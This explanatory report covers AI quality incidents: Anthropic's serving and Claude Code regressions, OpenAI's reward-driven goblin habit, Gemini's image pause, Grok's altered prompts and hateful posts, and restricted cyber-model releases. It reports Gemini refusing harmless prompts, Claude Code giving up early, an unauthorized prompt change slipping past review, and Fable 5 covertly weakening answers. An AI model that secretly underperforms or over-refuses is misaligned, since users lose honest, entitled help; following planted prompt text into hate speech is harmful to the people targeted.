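Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. From 5 August, software sent some ordinary short requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, accidentally sent them more short requests, and the affected share peaked at 16% on 31 August. Anthropic did not explain why these servers answered short requests badly.

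On 25 August, Anthropic deployed the faulty configuration that put stray Thai and Chinese characters into answers generated on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error came from a change meant to speed up the software, and it could also cause obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest models at the time, until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

A third fault began with an attempted repair. It was in the compiler for the TPUs, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips. To choose the next token, software first finds the most likely candidates, an operation called top-k. Anthropic's models are spread across tens of chips, so sorting all the candidates takes time. The company used a faster, approximate method that could make mistakes among the least likely candidates, but those mistakes should not affect quality.

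In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the software should always pick that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to run them faster. In a simplified example, one step calculates the highest probability as 0.501 and another rounds it to 0.500. If the software keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.501, it discards the most likely one.

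On 26 August, engineers deployed code that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate top-k method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on what the chip had computed just before and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

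Engineers first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5, a small model. User reports later led them to suspect that it also affected Opus 3. They couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there too as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which turned out to reduce efficiency much less than it once had.

| Fault | Shipped | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August; much worse from 29 August | During an investigation that began in late August | Fix deployed 4 September; rollout complete on all platforms by 18 September |
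| Corrupted choice of tokens | 25 August | By 2 September | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | By 4 September in Haiku 3.5; by 12 September in Opus 3 | Rolled back on those dates |

Someone using Sonnet 4 in the last week of August may have encountered all three faults.

### Why canaries and benchmarks missed them

Anthropic had checked its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small canary groups. It later said its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Many programming benchmarks score only the finished code, so if a stray Thai word breaks one line, the model may read the error message, delete the word and still pass. A user would see the word and wait for the repair.

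Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude completes 80% of tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. Staff would need about a million tasks per version to detect that drop, by the usual sample-size formula. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the drop would be 3.2 points, and about 2,500 tasks per version would be enough. If staff separated the results by type of server, about 64 tasks from each type would be enough to detect the 20-point gap.

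Averages also hid the effect of sticky routing, which kept sending the same people to the wrong servers. Suppose 10,000 people send 50 messages each, and 0.8% of the messages (4,000) go to the wrong servers and get bad answers. If software routed every message independently, about a third of the people would get at least one bad answer, and nearly all of those would get only one or two. If it kept each person on one server, 80 people would get 50 bad answers each and the other 9,920 would get none. The average quality is the same in both cases, so a company that tracks only the average can't tell them apart.

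The actual pattern was somewhere in between. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and some had many. Staff could look for this pattern by counting how many people get several bad answers in a day, because with independent routing a person in the example would almost never get ten.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Looser rules would have helped engineers reproduce the faults but would have exposed users' private code and questions to more staff. Anthropic kept the rules and asked users to report bad answers through the thumbs-down button or a command in Claude Code.

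The symptoms also differed by platform, as the corrupted tokens and the compiler fault did not affect people who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Two users could therefore give accurate but conflicting reports of whether Sonnet 4 had become worse.

When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. The change had seemed routine, and staff had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes.

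### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and two related products, not in the servers. People who sent requests directly to Claude through the API were unaffected.

The lower default for reasoning effort took effect on 4 March. It shortened waits and made subscribers' usage limits last longer. A message in the program explained the change, but one user wrote on Hacker News that he learned of it only after his results "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work.

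Anthropic's April post-mortem dates the reversal to 7 April, but some users waited longer. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, the high default returned that day for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who paid through the API or a cloud provider. Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 got it back only in the week of 20 April, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). For them, the lower default lasted at least 47 days, rather than the 34 days to 7 April.

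The 26 March change was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. By then the servers' cached copy of the conversation would be gone anyway, so removing the old reasoning would make the session cheaper to resume.

Because of the bug, Claude kept only its most recent block of reasoning on each later turn. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, it lost even its reasoning about the current task. The repeated removals also stopped the servers from reusing their cached text, so a change meant to save computation increased it in those sessions. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

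The change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions resumed after more than an hour away. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One affected how Anthropic's internal version of the program queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

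Anthropic added the length limit to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7. That model tends to write more than its predecessor, and the limit was one of several measures to shorten its output. But the limit also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

### How overlapping changes hid their causes

Which faults a user encountered depended on the date, the subscription plan and how they worked. The table shows what could affect two subscribers who stayed on Opus 4.6 and kept Claude Code up to date:

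| Dates in 2026 | Team subscriber | Max subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower default | Lower default |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower default; lost reasoning after a break | Lower default; lost reasoning after a break |
| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning after a break | Lower default; lost reasoning after a break |
| 10–15 April | None of the three | Lower default |
| 16–19 April | Length limit | Lower default; length limit |

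A Team subscriber might have reported on 12 April that Claude Code was working again, while it was still worse for a Max subscriber than it had been in February. Someone who never left a session idle would not have run into the bug that erased reasoning. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. It began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems.

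Engineers found the fault in the prompt by ablation. They removed lines and reran the tests to measure the effect of each one. If the score rose without a line, that line was probably doing harm. They found the 3% drop this way, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

If a model passes about 70% of 500 tasks, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so sampling noise could easily hide or produce a three-point drop. Testing many lines also produces false alarms, about two for every 40 harmless lines tested at the 5% level. Finding the drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, although Anthropic did not name the evaluation or say how many tasks it included.

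Removing one line at a time can also miss harm that more than one line causes. If a prompt has two instructions to be brief, removing either one may change nothing because the other still applies. Anthropic said the length limit had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the effect of a line can depend on the rest of the prompt.

### Evidence from users' own logs

Claude Code saves session logs on the user's computer, and some users analysed theirs while Anthropic was still searching for the cause. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, complained on GitHub, where Anthropic collects reports about Claude Code, that the tool was "unusable for complex engineering tasks". She posted under a username, and reporters identified her through a LinkedIn post, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.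 Her analysis covered 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 sessions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

Laurenzo found that the average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times. She also used a script that flagged when Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. It flagged nothing before 8 March and about 10 cases a day from then until the end of the month. The increase began four days after Anthropic lowered the default effort.

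These figures are stronger evidence than most complaints because they count Claude's actions rather than users' impressions of its answers. But according to OpenClawEco's *Claude Code's Performance Degrades Significantly*, all the sessions came from four projects, so the figures can't show how common the problem was. There was also no control group on an older version, so the counts could have changed because the work became harder in March or the team changed its instructions to Claude. The results are comparable over time only if the script stayed the same.

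Laurenzo also estimated that Claude's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and Hacker News that Anthropic had stopped displaying the reasoning by default in February, and that this did not affect how much the model reasoned. Local logs no longer contained the reasoning text, and he thought its absence had probably influenced the analysis. The missing text weakens the estimate of reasoning length but not the counts of file reads, which don't depend on it.

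Cherny also named two changes that could have shortened the reasoning. One was the lower default in March. The other was adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason and became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a decline by late February.

Another user then sent reports from five sessions in which Claude had made things up. Cherny found that every request had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off while Anthropic investigated. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the reports soon had similar problems with adaptive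 thinking off.

Anthropic's post-mortem of 23 April doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so it leaves the February decline unexplained. Anthropic had told users about a specific suspicion, but it did not report the outcome in the post-mortem. Five sessions from one user can't establish a general fault, and Anthropic may have found that adaptive thinking was working as intended. InfoQ (2026) noted that the post-mortem also didn't address Reddit users' complaints that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model.

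Other users' logs were weaker evidence. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a report posted by the GitHub user benvanik, described a steady decline from February to March. But Claude had written the report, and had earlier deleted most of the January logs needed as a baseline. Cherny had warned that Claude may not detect reasoning that the logs don't show. A separate bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April, could also delete conversation history after 30 days even if the user had chosen to keep it longer.

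Users could produce better evidence by running the same tasks on a fixed version and on the current one. By the usual formula, detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70% takes about 256 tasks per version, which would be easier for a company than for one programmer. Running the tasks through both Claude Code and the API would also help locate a fault, as the API worked normally throughout March and April. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find and fix the problems.

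Some users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies, according to Fortune (2026), and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. LeadDev quoted Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, who welcomed the post-mortem but noted that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Both statements can be true, because the March change did not alter the model. But the change made medium effort the default in Claude Code, and Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly weaker results. It expected faster answers to make up for this, but its decision still lowered the quality of results for users who kept the default settings.

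### The promised fixes

Most of Anthropic's promises respond to a specific way that a fault escaped its checks:

| Post-mortem | What Anthropic promised or had already done | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More sensitive evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones | Benchmarks missed the decline |
| September 2025 | Run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users | Requests went to the wrong servers |
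| September 2025 | Test for unexpected characters during deployment (already added) | Corrupted tokens |
| September 2025 | Build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy | Engineers could read few conversations |
| April 2026 | Have more staff use the exact public build | Internal experiments hid the reasoning bug |
| April 2026 | Improve its automated code reviewer and let it see more of the related code | Reviews missed the reasoning bug |
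| April 2026 | Test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and continue ablations | Length limit |
| April 2026 | Restrict model-specific changes to the model they are meant for | The length limit reached older models |
| April 2026 | Use soak periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that could make models less capable | Lower default effort |

Anthropic tested one of these fixes on the original bug, which erased reasoning. Its code reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 and could see the related code, but missed it when it ran on Opus 4.6.

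The 2025 promises could not have prevented all the faults of 2026. Continuous tests on the servers would have shown healthy results in March and April because the faults were in the application. To catch them, Anthropic would have had to test through Claude Code itself and include sessions that a user leaves and later resumes.

The promised soak periods depend on staff recognising which changes could make a model less capable. Anthropic introduced the 26 March change as an efficiency improvement, so staff might not have put it through the slower process. A stricter rule would cover any change to the text the model receives, but it would affect many releases. Anthropic's changelog lists 17 versions of Claude Code in the first 18 days of April. If each had a one-week soak period, six or seven would overlap at any time, and staff would need separate random assignments to distinguish their effects.

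Users also wanted to know when the prompt changes. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said it felt deceptive to change the prompt after publishing benchmark results from an older one. Anthropic didn't mention the length limit in its release notes for 16 April, or the fix for the reasoning bug in those for 10 April. It promised to explain its product decisions on X and GitHub, but did not promise to announce every change to the prompt.

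Anthropic still chooses the default effort separately for each model. It set the default to high for Opus 4.8 in late May (Anthropic, 2026). For developers using the newer Opus 5.5, the default is medium and adaptive thinking is always on, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A stronger model at a lower setting may still give better answers than an older one at a higher setting, so users can't tell from the setting alone whether quality has fallen.

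### A verbal habit that grew across releases

OpenAI took months to explain a much less serious fault. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Staff measured the increase because a safety researcher had noticed the words and asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal habits. Staff didn't find the increase especially alarming at the time.

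The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and a second investigation found that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. As with the misrouted requests at Anthropic, a large effect in a small group was hard to see in the overall average.

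OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. A habit rewarded in one setting can spread to others during reinforcement learning. The model's answers can also be used as examples in later training, which strengthens the habit.

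OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even without the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against it. On 28 April, Willison (2026) quoted the instruction, which barred the model from talking about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI published its explanation the next day, after users had found and begun discussing the instruction, as reported in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

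## Switching off one feature

When a fault lies in one capability, a company can switch that capability off to stop the harm before it finds the cause. This works only if software can recognise requests for the capability and the application controls access to it. Image generation usually meets both conditions. In many chatbots, a language model reads the request and passes a description to a separate image model, so engineers can block that step while the chatbot continues to answer questions. OpenAI could not have paused GPT-4o's flattery this way, because the flattery could appear in any answer.

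A pause also helps when there is no good version to roll back to. Google was in that position in February 2024, when its chatbot Gemini had been making pictures for only three weeks.

But pausing a feature also blocks its good outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users ask a chatbot for a million images of people a day. Of these requests, 30,000 are for historical scenes, and the chatbot gets 18,000 of those wrong. Pausing all images of people would stop the 18,000 bad images but also block 982,000 good ones, about 55 for each bad one. A filter that caught 90% of the historical requests and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would block only about 30,000 good images, but 1,800 bad ones a day would still get through. If people are already looking for bad images to post online, a company may decide that 1,800 is too many.

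Pausing image generation also cuts off live evidence of how users react to the chatbot's images, so staff have to rely on offline evaluations and their own testing until they restore the feature for some users.

### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on 1 February 2024, for prompts in English, and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. On 21 February, complaints about Gemini's pictures of people spread on X. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* listed Black founding fathers of the United States, a female pope, and gay couples in response to requests for straight ones. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* also listed racially diverse Nazis. Gemini also seemed to refuse requests for white men. One user quoted in Morris (2024), *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints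 surge*, made a game of asking for a Caucasian man and had not yet succeeded.

Critics, mostly on the political right, took the pictures as proof of deliberate bias. Elon Musk called them "racist and anti-civilizational", and the New York Post accused Google of being "woke". Platformer thought the refusal to show white people was more likely a bug than a policy.

On Wednesday 21 February 2024 Google admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark". Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, defended showing a range of people for open-ended requests but said historical requests needed more nuance. On Thursday Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people. On Friday Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

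Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

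If that account is right, the critics were partly correct. The historically inaccurate pictures resulted from a deliberate choice to show a variety of people, though Google had not chosen to exclude white people.

Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. According to Platformer, Gemini rewrote users' prompts to add diversity before generating images, as OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 did. Such a rule could reasonably turn "a judge" into "an Asian woman judge", but it could also change a German soldier of the 1930s in the same way. Platformer blamed the rewriting for the refusals too, whereas Raghavan blamed the model's growing caution.

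Engineers could have deleted the rewriting rule in an afternoon, but it was there to correct another fault. Image models learn from pictures that overrepresent some groups, so an early version of Midjourney tended to answer a request for "a woman" with a pouting white woman. Without the rule, Gemini might have gone back to producing stereotypes. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work.

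### What Google disclosed about testing

Raghavan listed what Google had tuned the feature to avoid, including violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. He did not describe any pre-launch tests, or say how many people had tried the feature or whether anyone had noticed the fault. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. Willner, who had no inside knowledge of the project, guessed that the staff had lacked the resources to do the work properly in the time available.

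The fault would have been easy to find. If Gemini got 60% of historical pictures wrong, five historical prompts would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one bad picture. So either staff did not try such prompts, or they saw the results and Google launched anyway, or the model changed after they tested it. Raghavan said the model became more cautious "over time", which fits the third explanation for the refusals, but he did not say whether this happened before or after the launch. The remedy would be more varied test prompts in the first case, authority for testers to stop a launch in the second, and repeated tests on the live product in the third.

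A company that tunes for variety needs to test with two sets of prompts. The first contains open-ended requests, where ten pictures of the same kind of person count as a failure. The second contains specific and historical requests, where a picture that doesn't match the request counts as a failure. Google's tuning would have scored well on a test with only the first set.

Google also left the pause out of its public log of changes to Gemini, which has no entries between those for 21 February and 4 March.

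### The return of the feature

Google announced in late August 2024 that it would bring back images of people with Imagen 3, a newer model than Imagen 2, which the February version used. Google's *New in Gemini* described technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product fail. The better evaluation sets suggest that gaps in the old ones were part of the problem. The new version would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people, or images of children.

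Google brought the feature back in stages, starting with paying users:

| Date | Who could make images of people in Gemini | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 February 2024 | Users who wrote prompts in English | Google |
| Late August 2024 | Early access announced for Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise subscribers, in English | Google |
| 9 October 2024 | Gemini Advanced subscribers, in English | Google |
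| 21 October 2024 | Subscribers to the Gemini add-on for Workspace, Google's office software, in English | Google |
| By 7 February 2025 | Business and Enterprise customers inside Docs, Gmail and other Workspace apps, in English | Google |
| Late February 2025 | Some free accounts | Li |

The October dates come from Google's *Release updates*, and the date for Workspace apps comes from a weekly summary by Google (2025). Google did not explain why its log recorded the feature for Advanced subscribers about six weeks after the company announced early access. Abner Li of the news site 9to5Google reported the last stage in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*. Until then, free users who asked for a picture of a person got a message inviting them to subscribe.

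The feature had been live for 21 days when Google paused it. The pause lasted about six months for the first subscribers to regain access and a year for free users. Restoring it to subscribers first kept the early groups small but also gave people a reason to pay, and Google's announcements don't show which was the motive. Subscribers, like volunteer testers, may also differ from ordinary users.

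Google changed the model and the tests at the same time and published no failure rates for either version. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much each change helped or how often the new version still got historical requests wrong.

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies in public to people who mention its account on X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to xAI's statement quoted by Neowin (2025), someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt for these replies. Grok then began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog.

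xAI knew which text had changed and still had the old version, so it did not need a feature pause. It had restored the prompt by 16 May, as reported in The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). It did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Whoever made the change had got past the existing review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

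The Decoder doubted that publishing prompts would be enough. In February, xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for a prompt change that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. After xAI removed that change, Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer, so something besides the prompt may also have influenced them.

In a worse incident in July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed instructions for raping users of X, according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), a press release from US congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI traced the posts to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which accidentally brought back old instructions. Engineers found the three lines responsible by ablation, the method that Anthropic later used on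 Claude Code's prompt. The lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to follow the tone of a thread full of hate speech.

The update was live for 16 hours, which puts the switch-off at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI noticed the bad replies that morning, so it left Grok posting for at least three hours while it investigated. It could have paused the replies first and looked for the lines afterwards, as Google did with its pictures.

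xAI switched off only Grok's public replies. Users could still chat with Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. This division matched xAI's diagnosis, because the old instructions concerned how Grok interpreted posts on X. It also stopped the part that did the most damage, since anyone on X could read a public reply. xAI also began deleting the posts, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported, though people may already have copied them.

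It is less clear whether the old instructions were the whole cause. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model (quoted in Maginative, 2025). In August, xAI told lawmakers that the cause was "a bug, plain and simple", according to a letter obtained by Jewish Insider.

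These explanations are compatible. The ablations are good evidence that the three lines triggered the posts, but most of the wording is mild, and a model with different training might have followed it without praising Hitler. If Musk was right about the weights, deleting the lines removed the trigger but left the tendency in place, including in private chat.

The measures xAI promised in May did little to prevent the July incident. The old lines came in through a different part of the code, so people reading the published prompt would probably not have seen them. By xAI's account, staff noticed the replies only the morning after a late-evening update. Either the round-the-clock team was not yet working, or it missed any bad replies overnight. Grok was replying on X again within days, because removing text from a prompt takes much less time than rebuilding an image feature.

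### Two pauses in 2026

In January 2026, users were making sexualised images of real women and children with Grok, at a rate researchers estimated at thousands an hour (Nolan, 2026). On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such images, and may deter some subscribers because xAI holds their details. But subscribers could still make the images, and so could anyone with the separate Grok app, which still worked without a subscription (Arab News, *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users*, 2026). *Grok turns off AI image generator for most users* (Capacity, 2026) reported that non-subscribers could apparently still edit images.

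Five days later, xAI announced a block on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block applied to every X user, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The first measure had only restricted who could use the feature. Before announcing a pause, a company should list every way to reach the capability, including other apps, editing tools and the API, and test each one after the switch-off.

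In July 2026, Meta switched off a feature that worked as designed. On 7 July it had launched Muse Image in its Meta AI chatbot, with a function that let people generate images using public Instagram accounts. Critics, including a Hollywood union, objected on privacy grounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Meta discontinued the function after three days, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026).

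Better pictures would not have answered the objection, and an A/B test might well have favoured the function, because it measures only the people who make the images. The people with a reason to object are those whose photographs the function uses, and many of them may never have opened the chatbot. The same is true of the women in Grok's images. To detect this kind of harm before launch, a company would have to ask account holders whether they agree to the use of their pictures, or limit the function to accounts whose owners have opted in.

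## Restricted release and withdrawal of highly capable models

The staged rollouts described so far limit how many people get an update at first. This works poorly when a single user could do great harm, for example by using a model to break into a hospital's network. A randomly chosen 1% of users contains about 1% of the attackers, and an attacker may need the model for only a day. User feedback doesn't help either, because a criminal who gets working attack code has no reason to report it. Companies therefore choose who gets access to highly capable models and what the models will do for each group.

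### GPT-2, released one size at a time

OpenAI tried a simple version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the company feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI had built four sizes of the model and released them from smallest to largest. It published the version with 124 million parameters (weights) in February, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the 1.5 billion version in November.

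OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks. Four academic partners got early access for research on disinformation, extremism, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Staff also monitored online forums where people organise disinformation and abuse, and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2. It came mostly from people with little technical skill and had declined by the May release. But staff could not observe skilled groups such as state-backed hackers, so the monitoring revealed little about the people best able to do harm.

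The delay also depended on nobody else building a similar model. Within the year, a student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group released its model. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could reproduce the results.

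*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the staged release as contested at the time but still recommended. It adds that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so the length of each stage limits what researchers can learn in that time.

### Tiers of access

Companies that run a model on their own servers can control access more precisely than OpenAI could with GPT-2. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In June the company released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and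 was limited to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

The safeguards that separate the two include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of dangerous use. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about hacking or biology, the software notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

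OpenAI uses similar tiers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work after finding that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. In September OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of customers and held back its strongest cyber features.

In November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding security flaws and showing how attackers could use them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that these customers were in Daybreak Red, OpenAI's tier for authorised work such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. All Daybreak Red customers got the older GPT-5.6 Cyber the same day and were due to get the new model within weeks.

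| Model | Date in 2026 | First users outside the company | What the company kept from the general public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | The model without Fable 5's safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Customers approved by the US government | The whole model, until July |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | A limited set of customers | The strongest cyber features |
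| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | A restricted group | The whole model |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | A few Daybreak Red customers | The whole model |

Google withheld Argon for safety reasons, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By November, three of the largest developers had held back some of their most capable models.

### Whether a head start helps defenders

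The main argument for tiers is that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good tool. GPT-6 Cyber shows how many they might find. According to CNA, OpenAI used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Of these vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability.

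Finding a software flaw protects nobody until the software's maintainers check the patch and the owners of affected machines install it, so the value of giving defenders a head start depends on how long it lasts. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. Once a comparable model is freely available, restrictions on the original do little to stop people who are willing to use the other one.

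The Vanguard USA reports complaints from security researchers that limits on Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for defenders, leave them worse equipped than attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. A large bank can pass OpenAI's checks more easily than the one person who looks after a small hospital's computers, though the hospital may need the help more.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* considers delaying public release only until it would not advance what attackers can do, while defenders work with much stronger models. The article warns that this would take discipline. It says biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a company can refuse requests about them without hurting many defenders. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders ask for nearly the same things, so a refusal often affects both.

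*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose the early users, because outside testers may soften their findings if the developer can cut off their access. In June 2026 the US government took on part of that role, but to limit who got the models rather than to protect testers.

### Limits that Anthropic hid from users

Anthropic first had to change Fable 5's safeguards within a day of releasing the model. According to its 319-page system card, Fable would give deliberately weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

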